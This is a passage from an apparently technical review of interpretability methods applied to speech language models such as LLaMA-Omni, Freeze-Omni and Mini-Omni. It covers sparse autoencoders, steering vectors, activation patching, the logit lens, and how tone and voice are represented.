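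Refitting has limits too. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models for five rounds on their own output. SAEs fitted before this training became steadily worse at reconstruction than they were in a comparison model trained on real text. Refitting mostly restored the reconstruction. In Pythia-160M, however, a probe limited to the few best features still performed worse than in the comparison model, while a probe using all the features recovered.

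A simplified SAE with no sparsity explains how this can happen. Suppose its features are the perpendicular columns of a matrix $W$, and refitting rotates them by $Q$ to give $W'=WQ$. The reconstruction depends only on $WW^\top$, and

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so it stays exactly the same. Each new feature, however, is a mixture of the old ones, and a concept that used to have its own feature may now be spread over many. Self-generated text damaged these models far more than ordinary fine-tuning would, so the size of the effect says little about speech training. But anyone who refits an SAE to a speech model should test single features as well as reconstruction.

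A crosscoder could replace the old dictionary with one learned jointly from the model before and after fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies this method. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-Omni, a crosscoder could show which features speech training had added or altered. A second method changes the fine-tuning so that the old dictionary still works. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that an existing SAE broke down on a fine-tuned image model, but kept working when training penalised movement away from the original representations. A team retraining LLaMA-Omni could add a similar penalty.

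### Steering vectors after fine-tuning

Steering vectors seem to still work after fine-tuning, though often less well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's performance at mathematics and transferred them between related models. Vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the base model 28% of the improvement it got from vectors trained on the base model itself. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5 models were 36% and 38%.

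*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that vectors made to change the persona of Llama-2-7b-chat transferred well to Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They also worked in Chinese on a model further trained on Chinese instructions.

The two results may differ because of the task, since a persona is probably easier to shift than mathematical accuracy. The models in both results read text, while LLaMA-Omni also takes speech, so its input would differ as well as its weights. The sensible first test is to try Llama's vectors in LLaMA-Omni at several strengths, on typed questions and then on the same questions spoken.

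### Which weights the text answers depend on

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, looked inside LLaMA-Omni's own training procedure. They didn't use the released model. They repeated its first stage, in which the backbone learns to answer spoken questions in text, with Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B on other data. They defined the importance of a weight $\theta_i$ as the change in the model's loss $L$ on a dataset $D$ when that weight becomes zero:

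$$I_i=\big|L(D,\theta)-L(D,\theta\mid\theta_i=0)\big|\;\approx\;\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|$$

The exact version would need a separate test for each of several billion weights. The approximation multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in that weight. Ordinary training code computes all the gradients together.

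To check the scores, they set 3% of the weights to zero and measured perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token. For the trained 8B model with typed questions, perplexity was 3.12 with no weights zeroed. Zeroing the least important 3% raised it to 3.19, a random 3% to 5.47, and the most important 3% to about 260,000. The results for spoken questions followed the same pattern, so the scores identify weights the model depends on.

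They then added up the importance of the weights in each layer for text input, before and after speech training. In the 1B model, the peak moved from the later-middle layers to much earlier ones. In the 8B model, the curve roughly kept its shape but fell at every layer. Accuracy on typed questions fell as well:

| Training of the 8B model | Web Questions, typed (%) | Web Questions, spoken (%) | Llama Questions, typed (%) | Llama Questions, spoken (%) |
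|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speech training | 58.7 | – | 84.7 | – |
| All weights | 55.7 | 38.7 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 57.6 | 39.6 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | 56.7 | 42.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

Layer-wise learning rates slow down training where the text model has most to lose. Each layer's rate is multiplied by

$$1-0.4\cdot\frac{I_{\text{layer}}-I_{\min}}{I_{\max}-I_{\min}}$$

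so the most important layer learns at 60% of the normal speed and the least important at full speed. Both this method and LoRA kept the importance curve closer to the original and preserved more text accuracy than training all the weights. LoRA also gave the best spoken answers.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the shift in importance is the main cause of the lost text ability. Their experiments don't establish that, because both remedies also limit how far the weights can move, which could protect text ability in other ways. The benefit of LoRA also depends on its rank. With rank 24 instead of 16, accuracy on typed questions from Web Questions was 54.7%, lower than after training all the weights.

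Importance scores are only indirect evidence of whether interpretability tools still work. They show where the loss is sensitive, while a probe or an SAE depends on the directions that hidden states use to represent things. A layer's total importance could change without those directions rotating, or stay the same when they do. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also computed the scores on part of the training data. Gradients usually shrink on data a model has learned, which might account for some of the fall across all layers of the 8B model. A direct test would be to run Llama Scope SAEs on the model's hidden states for typed questions before and after this training.

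The table also shows that training all the weights lowered the 8B model's score on typed Web Questions by 3 points, and that asking the trained model the same questions aloud lowered it by another 17. The importance scores don't cover this comparison.

### How much comes from training and how much from speech

Published benchmarks show even larger losses against a cascade. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) quotes an overall VoiceBench score of 37.51 for LLaMA-Omni, compared with 79.06 for Llama-3.1-8B reading transcripts from Whisper-large-v3. On URO-Bench, Freeze-Omni scored 48.28, while a cascade of Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 78.13. Freeze-Omni's backbone is frozen, so forgetting can't explain its lower score.

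These scores measure more than speech understanding. URO-Bench grades a transcript of the spoken reply, so mistakes in Freeze-Omni's speech decoder lower the score but aren't evidence about the backbone's hidden states. When Wang, Li and colleagues graded Freeze-Omni's text output on factual questions, it scored between 0.4 and 10 points below Qwen2 given typed questions, a much smaller gap than the 30 points here. VoiceBench combines factual and multiple-choice questions with tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and follows exact instructions about the form of an answer. LLaMA-Omni learned to give short conversational replies, which probably lowers its score on the instruction-following tests.

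To separate the causes, Xiang and colleagues trained eight models with a design close to LLaMA-Omni's first stage and the same speech encoder. They trained each of four Llama and Qwen2.5 backbones twice, once updating all weights and once using LoRA. They then gave every model the same VoiceBench questions in typed and spoken form.

On average, the models scored about 25 points lower on spoken questions than their backbones had before speech training. Xiang and colleagues attribute 8.79 points to damage from training, because the models had also become worse at typed questions. The other 16.46 are the difference between typed and spoken questions in the same trained model, which they call the modality gap. (Their tables reproduce the 8.79 only if the baseline is the cascade, which reads Whisper's transcripts. Perfect transcripts would probably make the damage from training look slightly larger.)

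The average hides a large difference between training methods. These are the overall scores for Llama-3.1-8B, the backbone that LLaMA-Omni uses:

| Training | Cascade, before speech training | Trained model, typed | Trained model, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 72.39 | 53.56 | 44.49 |
| LoRA | 72.39 | 71.43 | 49.10 |

With LoRA, nearly all of the loss appears when the input changes to speech. When all weights are trained, training itself lowers the score by 18.8 points, and switching to speech lowers it by another 9.1. LLaMA-Omni's first stage is closer to full training, so the conclusion that the modality gap matters most may not apply to it.

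More than half of those 18.8 points come from IFEval, the part of the benchmark that checks whether answers follow exact instructions. The IFEval score fell from 71 to 18, while the score on factual questions fell from 58 to 41. A model can thus lose a behavior such as following formats while keeping much of its knowledge, so a tool for studying factual recall might still work after training that breaks a tool for studying instruction-following.

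Xiang and colleagues looked for the modality gap in the hidden states. They averaged the states over a spoken question and over its transcript, then compared the two averages layer by layer. In deeper layers, the averages pointed in more similar directions but were farther apart. Part of that growth in distance may only reflect vector length, since hidden-state vectors tend to get longer in later layers, and longer vectors at the same angle are farther apart. They also matched each text token to its best-matching speech position and found that these positions mostly follow the same order as the text.

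Among the models trained with LoRA, those with better-aligned directions had smaller gaps ($R^2=0.75$, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The relationship was weaker when all weights were trained ($R^2=0.39$).

Interventions gave similarly mixed results. The researchers rotated the vectors at the three speech positions that matched their text tokens worst, so that they pointed in the same direction as the text vectors. For the LoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 45.75% to 49.19%. In one example, the model had misrecognized "Brittany" as "Britain", and the change corrected its answer. For the version with all weights trained, accuracy fell from 36.53% to 32.91%. Both versions did worse when the researchers matched the vectors' lengths instead of their directions.

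If these patterns hold in LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni, tools that depend on a vector's direction should work better on speech than tools that depend on its length. Llama Scope's SAEs are sensitive to both, because a feature becomes active only above a fixed threshold. A speech vector with the right direction but an unusual length could activate too many features or too few.

### Tracing facts from spoken questions

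The closest direct test of text mechanisms on speech is a master's thesis by Modica and Landin (2025), *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*. They studied Spirit LM, which adds HuBERT speech units to the vocabulary of the text model Llama-2-7B, for both input and output. It was trained on sequences that switch between speech and text.

The thesis uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the second input is the same sentence with random noise added to its subject. In "The capital of Italy is", the noise is added to "Italy". A component matters if restoring its original activation makes "Rome" likely again. For spoken sentences, a forced aligner (a program that matches a recording to its transcript) finds the units that belong to the subject.

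The total effect is the fall in the correct answer's probability when noise covers the subject. Modica and Landin measured it for typed sentences in the original Llama 2 and for typed and spoken sentences in Spirit LM:

| Model and input | Sentences | Total effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, typed | 754 | 51 |
| Spirit LM, typed | 754 | 49 |
| Spirit LM, spoken | 754 | 1.9 |
| Spirit LM, spoken, only sentences it completes correctly from speech | 70 | 16.9 |

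For typed sentences, the important components were also in nearly the same places in both models, mainly in middle layers at the subject's last token and in upper layers at the end of the sentence, so the text mechanism survived speech training. For spoken sentences, the pattern around the subject was much weaker. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the work, concludes that the recall mechanisms carry over only partly.

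The effect is faint partly because noise can't lower a probability by more than its starting value, and Spirit LM was rarely confident about spoken sentences. Across the full dataset, it completed 73.86% of typed sentences correctly but only 11.00% of spoken ones, and gave the right answer an average probability of 1.76% from speech. A total effect of 1.9 points therefore mainly reflects how seldom the model recalled the fact. The 70 sentences it could complete are a fairer test, and the effect was nine times as large for them.

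Spirit LM also differs from the three systems here. Its training mixed text and speech, which may have preserved the text mechanism better than LLaMA-Omni's first training stage does. It takes discrete units as input, whereas LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni take continuous vectors. The thesis reports results only for written answers and leaves spoken output for later work.

### A proposed experiment on LLaMA-Omni

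LLaMA-Omni is a good model for continuing this work because its text and speech come from the same hidden state. No one has reported running the experiment proposed below.

1. Synthesise "What is the capital of Italy?" and "What is the capital of Germany?" in the same voice, and add silence so that both recordings have the same length. The country comes last, so the earlier words can be identical. Keep only pairs that LLaMA-Omni answers correctly.
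2. Use a forced aligner to locate the country. Each position covers a tenth of a second, so if "Italy" lasts from 1.10 to 1.55 seconds, it fills positions 12 to 16.
3. Force the written answer to begin "The capital is". The next token should be "Rome" in one run and "Berlin" in the other, after a check that each is a single token.
4. Run the Germany question again, replacing the states at the country's positions with those from the Italy run, one layer at a time.

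The text measure is the difference between two logits, the scores that the text head gives before softmax:

$$D=z_{\text{Rome}}-z_{\text{Berlin}},\qquad E_{\text{text}}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{Germany}}}{D_{\text{Italy}}-D_{\text{Germany}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 8 in the Italy run, −7 in the Germany run and 4 after patching. Then $E_{\text{text}}=11/15=0.73$, so the patched layer carries most of the information that separates the two answers. In Spirit LM, a low starting probability made the effect look small, and dividing by the full difference prevents this. Swapping recordings also avoids choosing how much noise to add to continuous speech vectors.

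The speech measure uses the 25 copies of the state that predicts the city. Let $u_{\text{Rome}}$ and $u_{\text{Berlin}}$ be the speech units that the two normal runs produce from those copies. From the probabilities that CTC gives to these two sequences, the speech score is

$$G=\log P(u_{\text{Rome}})-\log P(u_{\text{Berlin}})$$

Putting $G$ in place of $D$ gives $E_{\text{speech}}$. If the normal runs leave all 25 copies blank, the speech decoder must be waiting for the next state. That would answer the earlier question about "sofa" and "couch", and the measurement would have to include the next state as well.

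The two effects may well rise at the same layer, since the text head and the speech decoder depend on the same state. If $E_{\text{text}}$ is high and $E_{\text{speech}}$ stays low, the decoder is using something in the state that the text head does not use. To check that the speech measure works, a researcher can patch only the state sent to the speech decoder, which should change the spoken answer to "Rome" and leave the written answer as "Berlin".

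Testing typed versions of the same questions in both LLaMA-Omni and the original Llama would complete Modica and Landin's comparison. If spoken and typed questions depend on the same layers, earlier work on factual recall in Llama can guide research on the speech model. A weaker effect at the country's positions would be ambiguous, because Whisper's encoder processes the whole recording at once and may spread information about "Italy" to neighbouring positions. Patching a wider stretch of the recording would test for this. Repeating the patch with a recording about Italy in a different voice would show whether the copied states represent the country or depend on a close match in sound.

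## Whether the model processes what it hears as text

Interpretability tools built for text are easiest to reuse if the backbone represents spoken words much as it represents written ones. The logit lens would then give readable words at speech positions, and features found in text would activate when the same words are spoken. If the backbone represents speech differently, the same tools would return noise at those positions or show only the part of the computation that resembles text.

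The experiments on this question used other speech models, most of which take in speech and answer in text. Some compare answers and others examine hidden states. Both kinds are needed because a model could answer like a cascade without containing a readable transcript, or contain a transcript without using it.

### Sharing a cascade's mistakes

A model that turns speech into text internally should answer like a cascade with the same backbone, and should even make the same mistakes. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks for which a transcript should be enough. For a recording $A$, its transcript $T$ and the correct answer $Y$, the information that only the sound provides is

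$$\Delta I_Y=I(A;Y)-I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The difference should be close to zero for the topic of a news story and larger for sarcasm.

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which two systems give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. When sorting news stories into four topics, the speech model Ultravox, built on Llama-3.1-8B, reached a kappa of 0.93 with a cascade of Whisper-large-v3 and the same Llama model. If both systems use each of the four labels equally often, they agree on about 95% of the stories.

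When both systems were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. But the transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors. For example, both systems classified a story about Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of science and technology. Such errors come from how Llama distinguishes topics, so a model that extracted the meaning without an internal transcript would probably make them too. Shared mishearings are better evidence of an internal transcript. In one question, "mountie" was misheard as "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and both systems answered New York City instead of Toronto.

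Agreement was lower on other tasks, with a kappa of 0.78 for commonsense questions and 0.75 for judging whether a film review is positive. Two cascades that shared a backbone but used recognisers of different quality agreed at 0.93 to 0.98, so Ultravox isn't fully equivalent to its cascade. The choice of backbone also matters, since kappa on the commonsense questions was only 0.65 when the cascade used Qwen2.5-7B.

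Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, at 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks. Billa attributes the difference to an encoder connected by cross-attention, in which the language model looks up audio vectors separately from its text. This explanation is doubtful, because *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen2-Audio's adaptor as a small feed-forward network that maps speech into the language model's embedding space, much as LLaMA-Omni's does. Some of the disagreement may also come from comparing two different language models. Billa's cascade used Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, but the measurements of Qwen2-Audio's hidden states go up to layer 31.

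The equivalence also weakens in noise. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, a Whisper-based cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy across the tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the film reviews and commonsense questions.

### Reading words at speech positions

Billa then applied the logit lens to Ultravox's speech positions and measured what share of the resulting tokens appeared in the correct transcript. The share was close to zero in the first half of the network, 8% at layer 20, and 34% at layer 31, the last layer. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July".

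At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's prediction of the next token. Llama learned to make these predictions from text, so "in July" may be a prediction of how the sentence continues rather than a misheard date. The 34% could include both words from the audio and words the model predicts will come next.

To test how much information this rough text contains, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B as if it were a transcript. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox at a kappa of 0.94, because a few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify the topic. On film reviews, kappa was only 0.14, and the copy scored 51%, no better than guessing, while Ultravox scored 84%. Ultravox must have had information about the reviews that this text lacked, such as the position of a "not". The missing information could still be text-like, since the lens keeps only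 the top token at each position.

Stronger evidence that words can be read from hidden states comes from models that continue speech with more speech. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models based on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 that represent speech as discrete units. The training data included interleaved sequences, which switch between text and speech mid-sentence. A sentence might begin with the written words "the monkey climbed", continue in speech units and end with the written word "tree". Sternberg and colleagues could read many of the spoken words from the models' hidden states, even though the models never had to transcribe speech.

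They used three methods:

- The logit lens finds words only in the form that the model's output layer can read.
- The latent lens compares the state with the average states that the same model produces for written words at the same layer, and ranks those words by cosine similarity.
- A linear probe learns to name the word from five million speech positions with known words.

A successful probe is the weakest evidence that the model processes speech as text, because a classifier can learn to recognise words from any good representation of their sound. The latent lens gives the most relevant evidence on whether tools built for text can be reused, because it tests whether spoken words produce states similar to those of written words.

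A word counted as recovered if its first token was among the ten best candidates at any position within the word and at any layer. This criterion, called recall@10, is easy to meet, since a word covering eight positions in a 28-layer model has 224 chances to appear. Sternberg and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 20 equally common but unspoken words for each spoken word, and these scored much lower. In the best model, recall@10 was 62% with the logit lens, 68% with the latent lens and 88% with the probe. The prompts were synthesised speech, but the logit lens scored even higher on recordings of natural speech, at 72%.

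In that model, speech tokens dominated the lens's predictions in the first few layers, text tokens dominated from about layer 2 to layer 25, and speech tokens dominated again in the final layers. Some readings changed partway through a word, so "Kingdom" first appeared as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack". An answer could also appear before the model produced it, as when "London" became readable during "The capital of the United Kingdom is".

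These results depend strongly on training. Sternberg and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.2-3B using the logit lens:

| Starting weights | Training data | Spoken words recovered (recall@10, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | One third interleaved, previously released model | 61.9 |
| Text model | One third interleaved, trained for this comparison | 48.8 |
| Text model | Two thirds interleaved | 49.1 |
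| Text model | Five sixths interleaved | 2.7 |
| Text model | Speech and text, never interleaved | 3.8 |
| Random | One third interleaved | 2.2 |
| Random | Speech and text, never interleaved | 5.8 |

Neither starting from a text model nor adding text to the training data is enough to make a model process what it hears as text. The published training recipes for Mini-Omni, LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni include no interleaved sequences of this kind, so the 62% figure may not hold for them.

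The 3.8% figure is also a poor guide to Mini-Omni, LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni, which all learned to write text in response to speech. The model without interleaving only had to continue speech with speech and text with text, so nothing in its training required it to connect the two. The comparison also used only the logit lens, and a low score doesn't rule out words stored in a form that the output layer can't decode.

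Across about 14 models, those with more readable words tended to score higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sternberg and colleagues did not test whether the readable words cause the higher scores.

### Removing the words and restoring the sound

Billa did attempt a causal test, using a method called LEACE. It finds the directions in the hidden state from which a linear classifier could read a label, then removes them while changing the state as little as possible. In simplified form,

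$$h'=h-Ph$$

where $Ph$ is the part of the state $h$ that lies along those directions. Billa used the first word of each recording as the label for text, which removed 159 dimensions out of about 4,096. Another version removed the directions that predict the sequence of characters. As controls, Billa removed 159 random dimensions, or two dimensions that predict pitch and energy. Each removal applied to nine layers at once, so that later layers could not restore what was missing.

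| Removed from Ultravox | News topics (%) | Film reviews (%) | Commonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 |
| First-word directions (159) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Character directions (49) | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 |
| Random directions (159) | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 |
| Pitch and energy (2) | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 |

Billa concludes that the models need their internal text to do the tasks. The random control does show that the choice of removed directions matters more than their number. But a model with no information about a film review should still score around 50% by guessing whether it is positive or negative, so Ultravox's score of 0% suggests that it had stopped giving valid answers.

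The removal also continued while the model was generating text, so it may have damaged Llama's ability to produce text at all. In that case, typed questions would fail too. A clearer test would remove the directions only at speech positions and repeat the full removal with typed questions as a control.

Activation patching avoids this problem because it restores information to a working model. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, took ten clips for which Qwen3-Omni answered correctly with sound and wrongly when they set the audio features to zero. They copied the hidden states at the audio positions from the normal run into the run with zeroed features. The clip has the same length in both runs, so the positions match.

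Copying the early layers restored the correct answer for all ten clips, copying the middle layers (about 35% to 80% of the network's depth) restored nine, and copying the last fifth restored none. The early layers' success is expected, because copying them gives the rest of the network nearly everything it would have received from the sound. The failure in the last fifth shows that the answer no longer depends on the audio positions by then. Copying the text positions in the middle layers instead also restored nine answers, so those positions already contained the needed information.

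However, the patches copied entire hidden states, including anything in them that doesn't resemble text. So they show that the model uses information at the audio positions, and roughly when, but not that it uses the readable words.

### Text-like without being a transcript

The words that Fan and colleagues found in Qwen3-Omni often differed from those in a transcript. Although the questions and clips were in English, 38.5% of the top readings were Chinese. On one music clip, the idea of music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The Qwen2 backbones of Mini-Omni and Freeze-Omni were also trained on a lot of Chinese text, so a researcher who searches their hidden states only for the English words in a recording could miss much of what the lens reveals.

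Some of the lens's readings seemed to be inferences. When asked to transcribe a clip about a president's resignation, the model produced only garbled text, but the lens showed "water" and "gate" at neighbouring positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transcription doesn't prove the words were never spoken.

Such examples are clearer than the average result. For multiple-choice questions, Fan and colleagues checked which printed option ranked highest at the audio positions in the middle layers, then changed only the sound. Balanced accuracy, which weights each answer option equally, was 40% with the correct clip, 32% with a different clip of the same category and 22% with silence, compared with 25% for guessing. The sound clearly influences the ranking, but the correct answer is far from the top for a typical clip, with a median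 rank of 2,297 out of about 152,000 tokens.

What enters the backbone may look less like text than what forms inside it. To examine this, Ògúnrèmí and colleagues took each vector $q$ from a speech model's adaptor and looked for the closest entry in the language model's table of token vectors $E$:

$$\arg\max_i\ \cos(q-m,\;E_i-m)$$

Subtracting $m$, the average token vector, prevents a direction common to all tokens from dominating the comparison. They then checked whether the nearest tokens matched the spoken word, its translation, a word of related meaning or the spoken word's sound, in that order.

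In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which use Whisper encoders, many matches reflected meaning. For example, one vector for the French *mardi* ("Tuesday") was closest to "Sunday". Phi-4-Multimodal's vectors more often matched pieces of English that spelled out the sound. For the French *mari* ("husband"), the nearest tokens were "mixtures", "aris" and "ari".

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder's training explains the difference. Whisper learned both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, while Phi-4's encoder learned only transcription. The three models also differ in their adaptors, backbones and training data, so the comparison can't show that encoder training is the cause. The method matched at most about half of the spoken words, depending on the model and language. The other vectors may contain information that no single token expresses.

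Later layers can work with words even when the input is sound-like. In Billa's tests, Phi-4-Multimodal's answers on news topics agreed with those of its matched cascade at a kappa of 0.85. Its backbone may combine the sound-like pieces into words over several layers. If so, an interpretability tool made for text would give poor results in the early layers and better results in later ones.

### Tone that the model represents but doesn't use

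Tone of voice is the clearest example of information that a transcript leaves out. A speech model could fail to respond to tone because the adaptor lost it, or because the backbone received it but made little use of it. Text tools such as the logit lens can help distinguish these two cases by checking for words in the model's vocabulary such as "angry" and "question".

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tracked information about a speaker's sex, language and emotion, as well as animal sounds, through three models. They gave prompts such as "The speaker's gender is" and checked which possible answer the lens ranked highest at each layer. When the final answer was correct, the information generally increased with depth. When it was wrong, the correct answer often became more readable in the middle layers and then less readable. Some of this pattern is guaranteed, because the last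 layer determines whether an answer counts as right or wrong. The main finding is the peak in the middle layers, which shows that the correct answer was readable before the model gave some of its wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues also stopped the last word of the prompt from attending to the audio. Accuracy usually fell noticeably, so the earlier words of the prompt had not collected all the information the model needed. A researcher who examines only text positions could miss an attribute that the model retrieves from the audio at the last word of the prompt.

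Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, studied tone more closely, using recordings in which the words stay the same or nearly the same but the intonation or emotion changes. They compared three conditions: a transcript alone, the audio, and a transcript with the tone described in words. The share of the possible improvement that the audio achieved is

$$\frac{R_{\text{audio}}-R_{\text{transcript}}}{R_{\text{description}}-R_{\text{transcript}}}$$

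where $R$ is the share of cases of the relevant tone that the model identifies, averaged over the emotions where there are several.

In seven of eleven combinations of model and dataset, the correct tone was readable in the later layers, but the audio helped less than a written description did. The most extreme case was DeSTA2.5-Audio, which connects a frozen Whisper-large-v3 encoder to Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe perfectly separated its hidden states for questions from those for statements, yet the model answered "statement" for every recording. It did better with emotions on another dataset, where it achieved 59% of the possible improvement.

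Peng and Nuchged then changed the hidden state at the position where the model gives its answer. They computed a steering vector from the average states for two opposite tones and added it at different strengths, which shifted the answer the expected way in all 18 cases. They also copied states between recordings with opposite emotions, and all 16 shifts went the expected way. Editing 33 to 102 features in sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers was enough to bring out the intended tone in 17 of 18 cases.

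These interventions show that the state can control the answer, but not that the model normally interprets tone correctly. Strong edits made the model give the new answer even for recordings where that answer was wrong. Most of the changes came late in the network, where the direction separating "happy" from "sad" recordings may be largely the same as the one that raises the score of the word "happy". For DeSTA2.5-Audio's emotion tests, the chosen layer was the last of 32.

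Information may also be readable but have no effect on the answer simply because it changes the scores too little. Suppose a model gives "question" a score of 3 for recordings of questions and 1 for recordings of statements, but always gives "statement" a score of 5. The scores distinguish the recordings perfectly, but the model answers "statement" every time.

### What this suggests for the three models

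Of the three models, LLaMA-Omni is the most similar to systems that have been tested. It shares its backbone with Ultravox, and its input side resembles that of DeSTA2.5-Audio, with the same frozen encoder and Llama model. LLaMA-Omni therefore probably handles the content of most questions in a text-like form that becomes readable mainly in the upper half of the network. It probably makes little use of tone.

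LLaMA-Omni only partly resembles DeSTA2.5-Audio. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-Omni's backbone to answer spoken questions without first writing a transcript, so training did less to encourage a full internal transcript. Its adaptor joins neighbouring frames, while DeSTA2.5-Audio's uses learned queries to collect information from the audio. The earlier DeSTA2 also received a written transcript along with the sound, and if DeSTA2.5-Audio does too, it has less need to extract words from the audio vectors. LLaMA-Omni may be worse than DeSTA2.5-Audio at handling tone, because speech synthesisers produced its training questions and the answers were written without regard to how the questions sounded.

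Phi-4-Multimodal is the best match for Freeze-Omni. Both encoders learned speech recognition without translation, and both adaptors produce one vector for every 80 milliseconds of audio. If Ògúnrèmí and colleagues are right about the encoder's role, Freeze-Omni's speech vectors should resemble spellings of sounds more than words of related meaning. But Phi-4-Multimodal's backbone has low-rank adapters for speech, which can help it interpret such vectors. Freeze-Omni's backbone is an unchanged Qwen2, and Wang and colleagues trained the encoder and adaptor to produce vectors it could already use. Because Qwen2 learned to process questions from text alone, this is a good reason to expect text-like states in its middle layers.

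Even if the model converts speech into a text-like state, that state may work less well than written text. Fan and colleagues studied 87 trivia questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly when they were written and incorrectly when they were spoken. The answer could be read from the middle layers for 83% of the written versions and 62% of the spoken ones. Some gap was likely because they chose questions on which speech had failed, but the result suggests that speech sometimes prevents the model from retrieving a fact it can retrieve from text. This could also explain part of Freeze-Omni's drop in accuracy on spoken trivia.

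None of the models in these experiments closely resembles Mini-Omni. Its Whisper encoder and feed-forward adaptor are similar to Qwen2-Audio's, and like the models that Sternberg and colleagues studied, it produces speech tokens from a network that began as a text model. Unlike those models, it takes continuous vectors as input, and it is smaller than any of the models tested, with only half a billion weights. Xie and Wu included speech recognition data in all three training stages, and in the last they trained the whole model. This trained the backbone extensively to turn speech into words, but also allowed it to develop its own representation of speech, which may not match Qwen2's representation of text.

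The logit lens could test whether Mini-Omni processes speech as text by passing the states at the question's positions through the model's text head. A question fills about five times as many positions in Mini-Omni as in LLaMA-Omni, so a score based on the best position would be higher by chance alone. To control for this, the test would need to be repeated with a different recording of the same length and the same target words. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the original score comes from the spoken question.

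## Where voice, pace and turn-taking are decided

The text of an answer leaves much about its spoken version unspecified, including the voice, pace, intonation and start time. In Mini-Omni, LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni, some of these properties depend on the backbone's hidden states, while others depend on added networks that tools made for a text model can't examine.

### What can reach the sound

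The table shows what can influence the next piece of sound in each design.

| Possible influence | Mini-Omni (public version) | LLaMA-Omni | Freeze-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen text token | Yes, through the context | Only through the next hidden state | Yes, as input to the speech decoder |
| The backbone's hidden state | Yes, seven audio heads read it | Yes, it is the decoder's only input | Yes, through the prefix |
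| Earlier audio tokens | Yes, through all 24 layers | No | Yes, inside the speech decoder |
| The recording of the question | Yes, through attention at every step | Only through the hidden state | Only through the hidden state |
| The last network before the waveform | SNAC's decoder | A vocoder that also sets durations | The codec's decoder |

LLaMA-Omni gives its language model the least influence over how the voice sounds. Llama's hidden state can affect the sound only by changing which of 1,000 speech units the decoder picks, and those units mostly encode speech sounds. Even if the hidden state represented a user's grief perfectly, the voice would sound the same unless the words changed.

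The difference between the designs is clearest in the speaker's identity. LLaMA-Omni's last network is HiFi-GAN, a common type of vocoder, which Fang and colleagues use to turn the units into speech in one standard voice. Swapping the vocoder can replace that speaker with another without changing the text or the units, but no edit to Llama's hidden states can do this.

Freeze-Omni is in nearly the same situation. Wang and colleagues tested its speech output with a single speaker. Their codec is a customised TiCodec, which has separate codes for properties that stay constant through a recording, such as the timbre of a voice. If the program supplies those codes as a constant, they fix the speaker before the speech decoder generates anything. Wang and colleagues plan to add more voices and to train the decoder to follow style instructions, so that it takes more of this information from the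 hidden state. The decoder can therefore already receive style information from the hidden state, but its current training makes little use of it.

In Mini-Omni, SNAC's decoder reproduces whatever voice the audio tokens encode, so the network itself has to choose the voice along with everything else. Those tokens return as input, which lets the network continue a voice it has started. The spoken answers it was trained on were synthetic, but Xie and Wu also taught it synthesis with speech recognition data that include recordings of many human speakers, so it may have learned several voices. They mention that the model can also take speaker and style embeddings as input, but they don't explain how or report a test.

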